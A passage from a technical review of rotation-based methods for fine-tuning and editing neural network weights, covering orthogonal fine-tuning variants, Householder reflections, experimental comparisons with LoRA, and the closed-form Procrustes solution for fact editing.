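The output-side rotation raises the energy by 58% without changing any singular value. Each new neuron is a mixture of the two old ones, dominated by the longer one, so the new neurons point in similar directions. The effect is stronger when the condition number is higher. The same rotation would leave the neurons about 11 degrees apart for diag(10, 1), but would keep them 90 degrees apart for diag(2, 2).

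### Which side the papers rotate

Orthogonal fine-tuning, the training method of Qiu and colleagues, is an input-side rotation in the convention y = Wx. They write the new matrix as RW, which would rotate the output in that convention, but their layer computes z = Wᵀx, with one neuron in each column. Transposing RW gives WᵀRᵀ, so Rᵀ acts on the input x before the neurons do. The claim that the method preserves the energy is therefore correct.

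In an extension of the method, each neuron also has its own scale factor, so W' = DWRᵀ in the row convention, where D is a diagonal matrix. This preserves the energy because D changes only the neurons' lengths. The order of the factors matters, because WRᵀD would rescale the inputs before rotating them, which generally changes the angles between neurons. Qiu and colleagues misplaced D in this way in the conference version of their paper. They later published a correction and explained that their code had been right.

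The two editing methods that compute a rotation directly rotate the outputs. Sun and colleagues multiply the matrix W_k in an image generator's cross-attention on the left by a rotation R, so the output for a text vector c becomes RW_k c. They correctly show that the columns of W_k, which they call neurons, keep their lengths and mutual angles. But they also appeal to earlier research on hyperspherical energy, where a neuron is the set of weights that produces one output, and in W_k those sets are the rows. In the worked example, the columns stay 90 degrees apart while the energy of the rows rises from 1.41 to 2.24.

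Xu and colleagues also multiply on the output side. They cite the 2018 energy paper for the idea that orthogonal transformations encode meaning by changing the angles of vectors. Their proofs concern the norm and the condition number. These proofs hold for multiplication on either side and do not depend on the energy.

Output-side rotation may still be a good choice, because the columns may be the more useful vectors to protect. If the columns of W_out are the values that a feed-forward layer adds to the token's vector, as Geva and colleagues proposed, then RW_out preserves their lengths and the angles between them. But the evidence about energy doesn't support this choice. Liu and colleagues, who developed SPHERE, found that failures in sequential editing coincided with shifts in energy, but they computed that energy from the rows. If such shifts do harm a model, an output-side rotation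 can cause that harm too.

Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues (2025), in *HOFT*, train rotations on both sides and take preserved energy to mean unchanged singular values. Neither condition implies the other. In the worked example, RW has the same singular values as W but more energy. Conversely, diag(4, 1) and diag(2, 1) have different singular values but the same energy, because their rows point in the same directions. Their argument that full flexibility requires two rotations is sound if the aim is to reach every matrix with the same singular values. For example, no output-side rotation of diag(2, 1) can produce WR, whose columns are 127 degrees apart. But contrary to their claim, the two-sided form doesn't always preserve the energy.

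In *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) present POET, a method that uses two-sided rotation to train language models from a random start. They describe rotations that preserve the energy as a special case of transformations that preserve the singular values, and they deliberately give up the stricter condition because it restricts training too much. They also quote a theorem that supports the two-sided form. If a linear transformation of matrices of a given non-square shape never changes the largest singular value, it must take each matrix W to LWR, where L and R are fixed orthogonal matrices.

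The POET paper argues only that the energy remains low. Its starting weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and a rotation chosen independently of them turns one typical random matrix into another. This argument can't be relied on when editing a trained network, because the weight matrix is no longer a random draw and the rotation is chosen to suit it.

### Which changes a rotation allows

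Written as an additive update, a rotation has ΔW = (R − I)W on the output side or ΔW = W(R − I) on the input side, which restricts the possible changes. For W + ΔW to be an output-side rotation of W, the Gram matrix of its columns must not change, which requires

WᵀΔW + ΔWᵀW + ΔWᵀΔW = 0

For a single column w that changes by δ, this means 2w·δ + ‖δ‖² = 0. A small change must therefore be almost perpendicular to the column, turning it without changing its length. The remaining entries of the equation keep the angles between columns fixed, so all the columns turn together as a rigid body.

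Restricting edits to rotations also limits the total change to the weights. The original matrix W and the edited matrix RW have the same Frobenius norm, so the distance between them is at most twice that norm, however many rotations an editor applies. With additive updates, the total change can grow without limit.

Counting free parameters gives a rough measure of how tight the restriction is. A d × d weight matrix has d² weights, and a d × d orthogonal matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, so a rotation on one side has slightly less than half the freedom of an unrestricted edit. Rotations on both sides can change everything except the d singular values. When d is 4,096, the matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and a two-sided edit fixes only the 4,096 singular values.

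When the matrix isn't square, rotations on its two sides differ in how much they can change it. W_out typically has four times as many columns as rows, so output-side rotations can change it in only about an eighth as many independent ways as an unrestricted edit can, while input-side rotations can change it in about seven-eighths as many.

### Householder reflections

A Householder reflection is an orthogonal matrix built from a single vector u:

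H = I − 2uuᵀ/‖u‖²

It reverses the part of a vector that lies along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u alone. Applying it to W gives

HW = W − (2/‖u‖²) u(uᵀW)

so ΔW is a single column, u, multiplied by a single row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one.

ROME's update is also rank-one, and the resemblance goes further. Suppose an editor wants the key k to produce the value v*, and v* happens to have the same length as the current output Wk. The reflection with u = v* − Wk sends Wk exactly to v*. Written side by side, the two updates are

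reflection: ΔW = (v* − Wk) (−2Wᵀu/‖u‖²)ᵀ

ROME: ΔW = (v* − Wk) (C₀⁻¹k/a)ᵀ

where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, as before. Both push the output in the same direction, v* − Wk. They differ in the row on the right, which determines how strongly the edit affects every other key. ROME takes that row from statistics on old keys, so as to disturb them as little as possible. In a reflection, W and u already determine the row, and the editor has no choice left.

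With W = diag(2, 1) as before, the input (1, 0) gives (2, 0). If we want it to give (0, 2) instead, we can use a reflection to swap the two output coordinates, which produces the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). Its singular values are still 2 and 1, but the input (0, 1), which used to give (0, 1), now gives (1, 0). ROME's additive formula, with C₀ set to the identity, produces the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), as it should, but the singular values are now 2.24 and 0, so every output lies on one line.

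Neither the Frobenius norm nor the condition number would reveal this collapse. The norm is still √5, and the condition number, which is calculated from only the nonzero singular values, has fallen from 2 to 1.

Larger changes need more reflections, but any d × d orthogonal matrix is a product of at most d of them. Moreno Arcas and colleagues write a product of r reflections compactly as I − US⁻¹Uᵀ, where the columns of U are the r vectors and S is a small triangular matrix computed from their inner products. The resulting ΔW has rank at most r, meaning it is a sum of at most r rank-one matrices. This makes rotation similar to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to W. Qiu and colleagues make the same connection in their 2023 paper on orthogonal fine-tuning, noting that the change to W has low rank whenever R − I does.

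### Multipliers that are not orthogonal

Multiplying by an arbitrary matrix guarantees none of these invariances. The simplest counterexample is scaling. Replacing W with αW keeps all the angles, the energy and the condition number, but it multiplies the norm and every singular value by α. In a small test, Sun and colleagues halved the key and value matrices of an image generator and found a negligible effect on its pictures of cats, so at least in that test, the model didn't depend on the exact norm that a rotation preserves.

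Scaling each neuron separately, as in the extension of orthogonal fine-tuning, also preserves the energy but can change the condition number. For example, multiplying the rows of diag(2, 1) by 2 and 1 gives diag(4, 1), which raises the condition number from 2 to 4. Qiu and colleagues found that this scaling generally improved their results. Moreno Arcas and colleagues also offer a version of their method with scale factors between the two rotations.

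A projection removes part of a vector instead of turning it. For a single direction u, one formula covers both projections and reflections:

I − αuuᵀ/‖u‖²

The matrix multiplies the part of a vector along u by 1 − α and leaves the rest unchanged. It is the identity when α = 0, a projection when α = 1 and a Householder reflection when α = 2. It is orthogonal only when α is 0 or 2. SPHERE's multiplier has the same form for several directions at once, but it multiplies ΔW rather than W, so the edited matrix isn't guaranteed to keep W's norm or energy.

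The word "orthogonal" can be misleading here, because projecting onto an orthogonal complement is different from multiplying by an orthogonal matrix. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) describes erasing concepts from an image generator by projecting the value vectors in cross-attention onto the orthogonal complement of the target concepts, which is the set of all directions perpendicular to them. Two value vectors that differ only in the part the projection removes become identical, and their difference cannot be recovered from the results. A reflection is an orthogonal matrix, so it loses nothing, and applying it a second time restores the original vectors.

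## Learning the rotation by training

Any orthogonal matrix preserves the singular values of W, but most would ruin the layer. A useful R must also make the network do something new. One way to find such a matrix is to train it by gradient descent while keeping W fixed. (Some editing methods instead compute it directly, without training.)

### Orthogonal fine-tuning

Qiu and colleagues introduced orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) in 2023 to adapt image generators. It replaces a layer's matrix W with

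W' = WR

and trains only R. Training starts from R = I, so the network initially behaves exactly as before. Afterwards the developer multiplies W by R once and stores the product, so the adapted network runs as fast as the original.

R is hard to keep orthogonal because ordinary gradient descent changes each entry separately. In two dimensions, a first step from the identity might give the matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1). This turns every vector by about 6 degrees but also makes it 0.5% longer. After 100 such steps, vectors would be 64% longer.

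OFT avoids this by training a different matrix, Q, and computing R from it with the Cayley transform:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

Q is skew-symmetric, meaning that Qᵀ = −Q. Its diagonal is zero and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above, so training can set the d(d − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal freely. Whatever their values, R is orthogonal. Transposing Q only flips its sign, so Rᵀ = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q), and

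RᵀR = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q)(I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹ = I

because I − Q and I + Q can trade places without changing the product. In the plane, Q has one free number q, and R is a rotation by 2 arctan q. Setting q to 0 gives no rotation and setting it to 1 gives a quarter turn. The transform never produces a reflection, but Qiu and colleagues found that this did not affect performance in practice.

They also tested a constrained variant, COFT, which requires ‖R − I‖ ≤ ε. For small Q, R is approximately I + 2Q, so COFT limits Q instead. Whenever a training step makes Q too large, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed matrix. A small ε keeps the model close to the original, while a large ε makes COFT behave like OFT.

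### Rotations with fewer parameters

A full rotation of 4,096 inputs has 8.4 million free parameters, far more than fine-tuning methods usually train per matrix. OFT reduces this number by splitting the d inputs into groups of b and rotating each group separately, which makes R a matrix of small blocks along the diagonal. Each block has b(b − 1)/2 parameters, for a total of d(b − 1)/2.

For a 128 × 128 matrix, Qiu and colleagues count 960 parameters for OFT with eight blocks and 2,048 for LoRA at rank 8. At the same settings, OFT loses this advantage on larger matrices, because its count grows with the square of the matrix's width, while LoRA's grows in proportion to the width. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, OFT has about 1.05 million parameters and LoRA has 65,536.

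Blocks also let two inputs mix only if their index numbers fall in the same group, which is an arbitrary restriction. *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by multiplying several sparse rotations in a pattern borrowed from the fast Fourier transform. With eight inputs, the first rotation acts on the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). The second acts on pairs two places apart, such as (1, 3), and the third on pairs four places apart, such as (1, 5). After all three, every input can affect every output, using 12 angles where a full rotation needs 28.

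This method, BOFT, has (b − 1)dm/2 free parameters for d inputs and m factors with blocks of size b, according to *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026). With 4,096 inputs and 2 × 2 blocks, 12 factors are enough to connect every input to every output, and they have 24,576 parameters. Moreno Arcas and colleagues list this setting as covering every orthogonal matrix, but it can't, because the full set has 8.4 million dimensions. Using factors saves parameters but slows training, because every step has to multiply them together.

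Each 2 × 2 block is a Givens rotation, which turns vectors in the plane of two coordinates, i and j, and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Its matrix is the identity except for cos θ at positions (i, i) and (j, j), −sin θ at (i, j) and sin θ at (j, i), so its only trainable parameter is the angle θ. *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation* (2024) uses these rotations as its basic unit.

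*Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation* (2024) describes another method, which uses a chain of r Householder reflections, each defined by one vector of d numbers. Reflecting a vector takes only an inner product and a subtraction, so the computer never has to build the d × d matrix R. A layer with n outputs takes on the order of d(r + n) operations, little more than the dn of the original layer when r is small. However, the reflections have to run one after another.

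HOFT avoids this by using the compact form I − US⁻¹Uᵀ, which a graphics processor can compute mostly in parallel. It approximates S⁻¹ with two terms of a series, and the error grows slowly with the number of reflections. A single reflection is never close to the identity, so HOFT starts with pairs of identical reflections, which cancel each other.

| Method, for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Free parameters | Main limitation |
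|---|---|---|
| Any rotation on one side | 8,386,560 | Requires inverting a large matrix |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 63,488 | Blocks do not mix |
| BOFT, 12 factors of 2 × 2 blocks | 24,576 | Many factors to multiply |
| Chain of 16 reflections | 65,536 | Reflections run in sequence |
| HOFT, 8 reflections on each side | 65,536 | Only approximately orthogonal |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | Does not preserve singular values |

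### Making training faster

The original OFT code multiplies W by R at every training step and then applies the product to the inputs. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OFTv2, which rotates the input first and then applies W. The result is the same because (WR)x = W(Rx). For a single input vector and a layer with d inputs and n outputs, this reduces the number of operations from about nd² to nd + d². But for a batch of T vectors, the rotation takes about Td² operations instead of nd², so the new order no longer saves arithmetic once T reaches n.

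OFTv2 also avoids the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform by using a truncated series:

(I − Q)⁻¹ ≈ I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵏ

The approximation is good when Q is small, as it usually is in fine-tuning because Q starts at zero. The resulting matrix equals R(I − Qᵏ⁺¹), where R is the true rotation, so it isn't exactly orthogonal. For a 53-degree turn in the plane, stopping at k = 5 makes every vector 1.6% too long.

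Qiu and colleagues report up to ten times faster training in their summary of the method, but their experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, showed a threefold speedup. Memory use fell to a third, comparable to LoRA's. LoRA still trained faster. On eight H100 processors, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems took 12 minutes 10 seconds with LoRA and 15 minutes 10 seconds with OFTv2. The 13-billion-parameter version took 17 minutes with LoRA and 19 minutes 50 seconds with OFTv2.

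Rotating the input also leaves the stored W untouched, so OFTv2 works with models whose weights have been compressed to a few bits each. Qiu and colleagues argue that rotation makes it safer to compress the weights again after merging, because it preserves the range of individual entries. Rotation doesn't preserve that range in general. A 45-degree rotation can turn the row (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which has the same length, but its largest entry is 41% bigger.

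### Performance on the trained task

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on two tasks. The first was to depict a particular subject, such as one person's cat, after training on a few photographs. They measured likeness with DINO, an image-recognition network that turns pictures into vectors. OFT scored 0.632, LoRA 0.613, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the full model, 0.614. The second task was to follow a map of where each object should appear. The regions in the generated pictures overlapped with the requested ones by 27.1% with OFT and 23.0% with LoRA.

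A second team did not reproduce the gap on the first task. In *ETHER*, Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024) measured a likeness of 0.660 for LoRA, 0.652 for OFT and 0.644 for DreamBooth. OFT's pictures matched their prompts slightly better than LoRA's (0.241 against 0.231), but OFT trained 11.6 million parameters and LoRA 0.8 million.

Results on language models are mixed too. On GLUE, a collection of English sentence-understanding tasks, the 184-million-parameter model DeBERTaV3-base averaged 88.3 after full fine-tuning, 88.5 with LoRA, 89.8 with OFT and 89.9 with BOFT. But AdaLoRA, an additive method that gives some layers a higher rank than others, reached 89.5. The BOFT paper reports these figures, and Bini and colleagues reprint them. When Bini and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, LoRA scored 43.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and OFT scored 42.9% with half as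 many trained parameters.

In 2025, Moreno Arcas and colleagues compared HOFT with LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. They trained four models on eight commonsense-reasoning datasets, using nearly the same number of parameters for each method.

| Average accuracy (%) | LoRA | DoRA | HOFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 87.0 | 87.1 | 87.4 |
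| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Phi4-14B | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.1 | 92.0 | 92.4 |

HOFT scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than LoRA on three models and 0.3 points lower on the fourth. Differences this small could be due to chance. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on Llama-3-8B with different random seeds, and the same method's score varied by about 0.4 points from run to run.

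### Forgetting

The main argument for rotation is that it preserves what a model has already learned, and none of these accuracy scores measures that directly. The 2023 experiments by Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence from long training runs. After 2,000 steps, DreamBooth produced collapsed images. Given a prompt for a cat wearing a yellow shirt, the LoRA-trained model drew a cat with yellow fur, while the OFT-trained model still followed the prompt. This suggests that OFT tolerates overtraining better, but the evidence is a visual comparison of sample images, not a test of the generator's other abilities.

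In their 2025 paper on OFTv2, Qiu and colleagues state that OFT prevents catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on new data, and cite the earlier OFT and BOFT papers as support. A stricter test would train a rotation and an additive update to the same score on a new task, then compare their scores on old tasks. If their scores on the new task differed, one method could appear to protect old knowledge merely because it had learned less.

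### Training on human preferences

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used rotation to address a side effect of training language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and increases the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. Since the preferred answer's probability can't exceed 1, training keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. The model can also unlearn harmless features of rejected answers, such as the token that ends them, and its answers then become too long and less varied.

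Yang and colleagues suspected that DPO disturbs the angles between neurons. They found that hyperspherical energy changed more when they lowered β, the DPO setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. As in sequential editing, the energy may only be changing along with everything else in the weights.

Yang and colleagues' method, RoPO, trains a rotation and a set of scale factors, which together amount to 0.0086% of the model's parameters. The rotation is a product of four sparse matrices of Givens rotations, which they claim can express any rotation. But in their formula each sparse matrix mixes only neighbouring coordinates, so the product can't move a value more than four places along the vector. The formula also puts the rotation on the output side, where it doesn't generally preserve the energy.

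Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked answers. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, and the LoRA column shows DPO with a rank-4 LoRA update.

| Win rate (%) | DPO | DPO with LoRA | RoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 14.8 | 16.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
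| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 20.9 | 12.1 | 26.2 |

RoPO had the highest win rates. Compared with ordinary DPO, it shortened Mistral's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 23%, but LoRA shortened them by 29%. Any tight restriction on the update, not just rotation, might therefore keep answers short.

Yang and colleagues also tested for forgetting. They trained a model on commonsense questions until it stopped improving, trained it further on instructions and preferences, and checked whether it could still answer the questions. They report no obvious forgetting with RoPO. Here too, the small number of trained parameters could explain the result just as well as the rotation.

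### Removing the orthogonality constraint

Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the orthogonality constraint matters by training OFT with and without it, on the task of generating images that follow a control signal. After 20 passes through the data, OFT followed the signal accurately, while the version without the constraint produced no realistic images and did not follow the signal.

A year later, Bini and colleagues repeated both of the 2023 tasks with Stable Diffusion and got a very different result. Their control, which they call Naive, replaces each of OFT's rotation blocks with an unrestricted block of the same size. Like OFT, it starts from the identity and trains on the same data.

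| Measure | OFT | Without orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the subject (DINO, higher is better) | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Match with the prompt (CLIP, higher is better) | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| Overlap with the requested regions (%, higher is better) | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Difference from real pictures (FID, lower is better) | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The two versions performed about equally well, although the unrestricted blocks changed the hyperspherical energy and OFT did not. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain why the 2023 result was so different. Bini and colleagues found that both versions worked best at the same rate, 0.0001, and that differences appeared at higher rates. An unrestricted matrix could fail in the way Qiu and colleagues describe if the training steps are too large.

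Bini and colleagues conclude that OFT is stable because it multiplies the weights, not because it preserves the energy, and that distance from the original weights matters more than angles. Their method, ETHER, multiplies W by a Householder reflection H = I − 2uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector. The Frobenius norm of H − I is 2 for every u, so even a very high learning rate can't push H further from the identity.

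A fixed distance has a drawback, because ETHER can't make a small change. A relaxed version, ETHER+, uses

H⁺ = I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ

on both sides of W, where u and v have length 1. If u = v, the two terms cancel and the weights don't change. Otherwise H⁺ is at most 2 from the identity. It is generally not orthogonal, and it changed the energy even more than the unrestricted blocks did. Even so, ETHER+ raised the overlap with the requested regions to 27.3%, from 24.5% with OFT, while training 0.4 million parameters instead of 13.2 million. It also kept working across a much wider range of learning rates.

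The control experiment is good evidence that these two tasks don't depend on preserving energy. The evidence that distance matters is weaker, because ETHER+ differs from OFT in several ways at once, including that it multiplies the weight matrix on both sides and that neither multiplier is an exact rotation. Plain ETHER, which is orthogonal and fixes the distance, scored 24.6% on overlap, almost the same as OFT, but only 0.567 on likeness. Bini and colleagues attribute the low likeness score to reflections, which they say change the weights too strongly for that task.

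COFT allows a cleaner comparison because it differs from OFT only in limiting distance. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, COFT scored 0.630 on likeness, compared with 0.632 for OFT, and 26.9% on overlap, compared with 27.1%. Limiting the distance therefore didn't raise scores when the learning rate was already suitable. It may mainly protect against a poorly chosen learning rate, and Qiu and colleagues also found that training was more stable with it.

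A d × d orthogonal matrix can be at most 2√d from the identity, so OFT's distance is bounded, although Bini and colleagues call it unbounded. For 1,024 inputs, the limit is 64. ETHER's distance also grows if it uses several blocks, each with its own reflection. With n blocks, the distance is 2√n, which is usually much smaller than OFT's limit.

### Later tests on language models

Hu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with PSOFT, a fine-tuning method that confines the rotation to the directions in which W is strongest. Within those directions, PSOFT learns a small rotation matrix, 424 × 424 in this test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions with three versions of this matrix: PSOFT's approximate rotation, an unrestricted matrix, and a matrix whose rows have length 1 but can be at any angle to each other. The scores are average accuracies (%) over three runs.

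| Version | Learning rate 0.0004 | Learning rate 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate rotation | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| Unrestricted | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Rows of length 1 | 81.1 | 81.2 |

The rotation did slightly better at the lower rate and slightly worse at the higher one. If orthogonality were essential, the unrestricted matrix should have done clearly worse at both. But the experiment didn't test an exact rotation, because PSOFT computes its rotation with a truncated series, and its singular values ranged from 0.864 to 1 instead of all being exactly 1. The unrestricted matrix may also not have needed a constraint to keep it near its starting point, since its rows started at length 1 and their lengths changed by only 0.006 on average.

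Controlling lengths had a larger effect in StelLA, which adds a low-rank matrix to W and requires the columns of its factors to be perpendicular to each other and have length 1. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 84.5% with unrestricted factors, 86.7% with columns of length 1, and 86.6% with columns that were also perpendicular, so the length constraint accounted for the whole gain. This shows that a gain that seems to come from orthogonality can come from fixing the lengths alone. StelLA doesn't rotate W, however, so the result doesn't show how an orthogonal multiplier would behave.

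Both experiments measure accuracy on the kind of question the model was trained to answer. They don't test whether a rotation preserves other abilities better than an unrestricted update that reaches the same accuracy.

### Training from scratch

POET, the method of Qiu and colleagues for training language models from a random start, keeps the starting matrix W₀ fixed and trains only the rotations on its two sides:

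W = LW₀R

The developer therefore fixes the singular values at the start, for example by setting them all to 1, whereas in ordinary training some of them grow large.

Training full rotations takes a lot of computing resources, so POET trains smaller ones in turn. It picks groups of coordinates at random, learns a rotation within each group, multiplies the result into the weights, and starts again from the identity with new groups. This restart also stops the errors of the approximate Cayley transform from building up. The combined rotations grow large early in training, turning a random test vector by about 50 degrees, and stay near that angle while the model keeps improving.

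Hu and colleagues found that POET's reported advantage depended on the number format used to store the weights. The released code stored them in 16 bits for both POET and AdamW, the standard optimizer. For a 130-million-parameter model trained on 0.2 billion tokens, POET's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) was 0.031 below AdamW's. With 32-bit storage, both methods improved and the gap shrank to 0.009. In a separate implementation, POET led by 0.061 after 2 billion tokens but trailed by 0.019 after 30 billion. These are single runs on small models, but they show that an early lead can reverse with longer training.

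Hu and colleagues' main experiments tested a different constraint. In models of 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, they divided the rows of each weight matrix into blocks and required the rows within each block to be perpendicular to one another. Each row's length was trained separately. In the smallest models, blocks of 8 rows raised the loss by about 0.001 compared with controlling the lengths alone, and blocks of 32 raised it by 0.004 to 0.005. At 3.1 billion parameters, the increase from blocks of 32 fell below 0.001. Controlling the lengths alone lowered the loss by 0.012 to 0.018 compared with a well-tuned standard optimizer.

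Rotating a trained matrix keeps the existing angles between its rows instead of making the rows perpendicular, so the finding that perpendicular rows don't help pretraining isn't direct evidence against OFT. The constraint could also change little, because the rows were already close to perpendicular without it. In the 360-million-parameter models trained with only row lengths controlled, the average absolute cosine between nearby rows was 0.030, compared with 0.025 for random directions.

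## Computing the rotation in closed form

Gradient descent finds a rotation through many small steps. If an editor already knows what the layer should output for certain inputs, a formula gives the rotation that comes closest to those outputs without training. Xu and colleagues use this formula to edit facts, and Sun and colleagues use it to erase concepts. The same algebra shows which edits a rotation can make exactly and which it can only approximate.

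### The orthogonal Procrustes problem

Let the columns of A be vectors that a layer puts out now, and the columns of B the vectors it should put out instead. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

‖RA − B‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is the sum of the squared distances between the rotated outputs and their targets. The name comes from a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit a bed. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966, and Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019), in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*, give a derivation that needs only linear algebra. In the notation used here, it starts by expanding the square:

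‖RA − B‖² = ‖RA‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBAᵀ)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since R preserves lengths, ‖RA‖ equals ‖A‖, so only the last term depends on R. Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing tr(RᵀM), where M = BAᵀ.

Now write M as its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ. A factor at the end of a product can move to the front without changing the trace, so

tr(RᵀM) = tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + … + z_ddσ_d, with Z = VᵀRᵀU

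Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its columns have length 1, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The singular values are never negative, so the sum can't be larger than σ₁ + … + σ_d. It reaches that maximum when Z = I, which gives

R = UVᵀ

The formula keeps the rotation in M and replaces its singular values σ₁, …, σ_d with 1. The remaining error is ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d).

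Omitting the transpose from tr(RᵀM) reverses the rotation that maximizes it. Sun and colleagues, who call the rotation P, write the quantity to maximize as tr(PM), which is largest at P = VUᵀ. Their final formula, P = UVᵀ, is still correct for their M.

### Reflections, ties and cost

UVᵀ can turn out to be a reflection. An orthogonal matrix has determinant 1 if it is a rotation and −1 if it includes a reflection, and some applications, such as comparing the shapes of two curves, allow only rotations. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the best pure rotation in that case is

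R = U diag(1, …, 1, −1) Vᵀ

which reverses the direction with the smallest singular value and raises the squared error by 4σ_d. Editors have little reason to make this correction, because reflections preserve lengths and angles just as rotations do.

The solution isn't always unique. If a singular value of M is zero, the matching direction adds nothing to the trace however R turns it, so the best orthogonal matrix is unique only if M has full rank (*LDLE*, 2021). When reflections are ruled out, the solution is still unique if just one singular value is zero, because the determinant fixes the remaining choice of sign (*Camera Pose Revisited*, 2026). But ruling out reflections can also make the solution non-unique. *On the closed-form solution of the rotation matrix arising in computer vision* (2009) describes the case in which M has a negative determinant and its smallest singular value is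 repeated, so the correction could reverse any of several directions and lower the trace by the same amount.

In practice, M often has many zero singular values, because its rank can't exceed the number of examples. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) fitted rotations to 750 pairs of vectors from language models whose vectors have at least 3,072 entries, which left R undetermined in thousands of directions. Those directions carried at most 1.7% of a new vector, and switching to the R closest to the identity among the equally good fits changed the results by less than 0.001. Someone editing a network should probably use that R too, since an arbitrary one could rotate outputs unrelated to the edit.

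For a layer with d outputs, M is a d × d matrix however many facts the editor supplies. Its singular value decomposition takes on the order of d³ operations, so doubling d multiplies the work by eight. This is practical at current sizes. *RCPU* (Haruta, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) used the formula while shrinking the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-7B, and the whole procedure took 8 to 9 seconds per layer on one graphics processor. MEMIT's formula also takes cubic time, because it inverts a matrix as wide as the layer's input.

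### From an edit to a Procrustes problem

MEMIT balances errors on old facts against errors on new ones. If the edited matrix has to be RW, the same objective becomes

λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

As before, K₀ holds the keys to preserve, K₁ the keys to edit and V₁ their new values, while λ sets how much the preserved outputs count. Xu and colleagues turn this into a single Procrustes problem by placing the two groups side by side:

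A = [√λ WK₀, WK₁] and B = [√λ WK₀, V₁]

The weight appears as a square root because the norm squares it again. Sun and colleagues stack their matrices in the same way but without λ. Multiplying out gives

M = BAᵀ = λWC₀Wᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀWᵀ

so the editor needs only C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ for the old keys, as in MEMIT. The first term is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If it were the only term and had full rank, U would equal V and R would be the identity. The second term pulls R away from the identity, and a larger λ makes it harder to do so.

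For large λ, a direct calculation (not taken from the editing papers) shows where the rotation can go. Take the principal directions of the preserved outputs as coordinate axes, and let s_i be the sum of the squared preserved outputs along axis i. For one new fact with old output y and new value v*, the best R turns the plane of axes i and j by approximately

(v*_i y_j − v*_j y_i) / (λ(s_i + s_j))

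radians. A rotation always involves two directions at once, and the sum in the denominator means that it is cheap only if the preserved outputs use neither of them much. One heavily used direction is enough to hold the whole plane nearly still.

No such formula exists for multiplication on the input side. With W' = WR, the expanded error contains the term ‖WRK‖², where K holds all the keys. This term changes with R because W stretches some directions more than others, so the step that reduced the problem to a trace no longer works. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025) face this version, the weighted orthogonal Procrustes problem, in *ProcrustesGPT*, where they rotate a language model's weights to make them easier to compress. They report that it has no simple analytical solution, so they write the rotation with a Cayley transform and search for it with the kind of iteration that the closed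 form was meant to avoid. Convenience is therefore one reason to rotate the outputs, regardless of which set of angles is more worth preserving.

### Which edits are exactly possible

The formula gives the best rotation, but even the best rotation may not be a good one. The exact conditions below follow from the definition of an orthogonal matrix and don't come from the editing papers.

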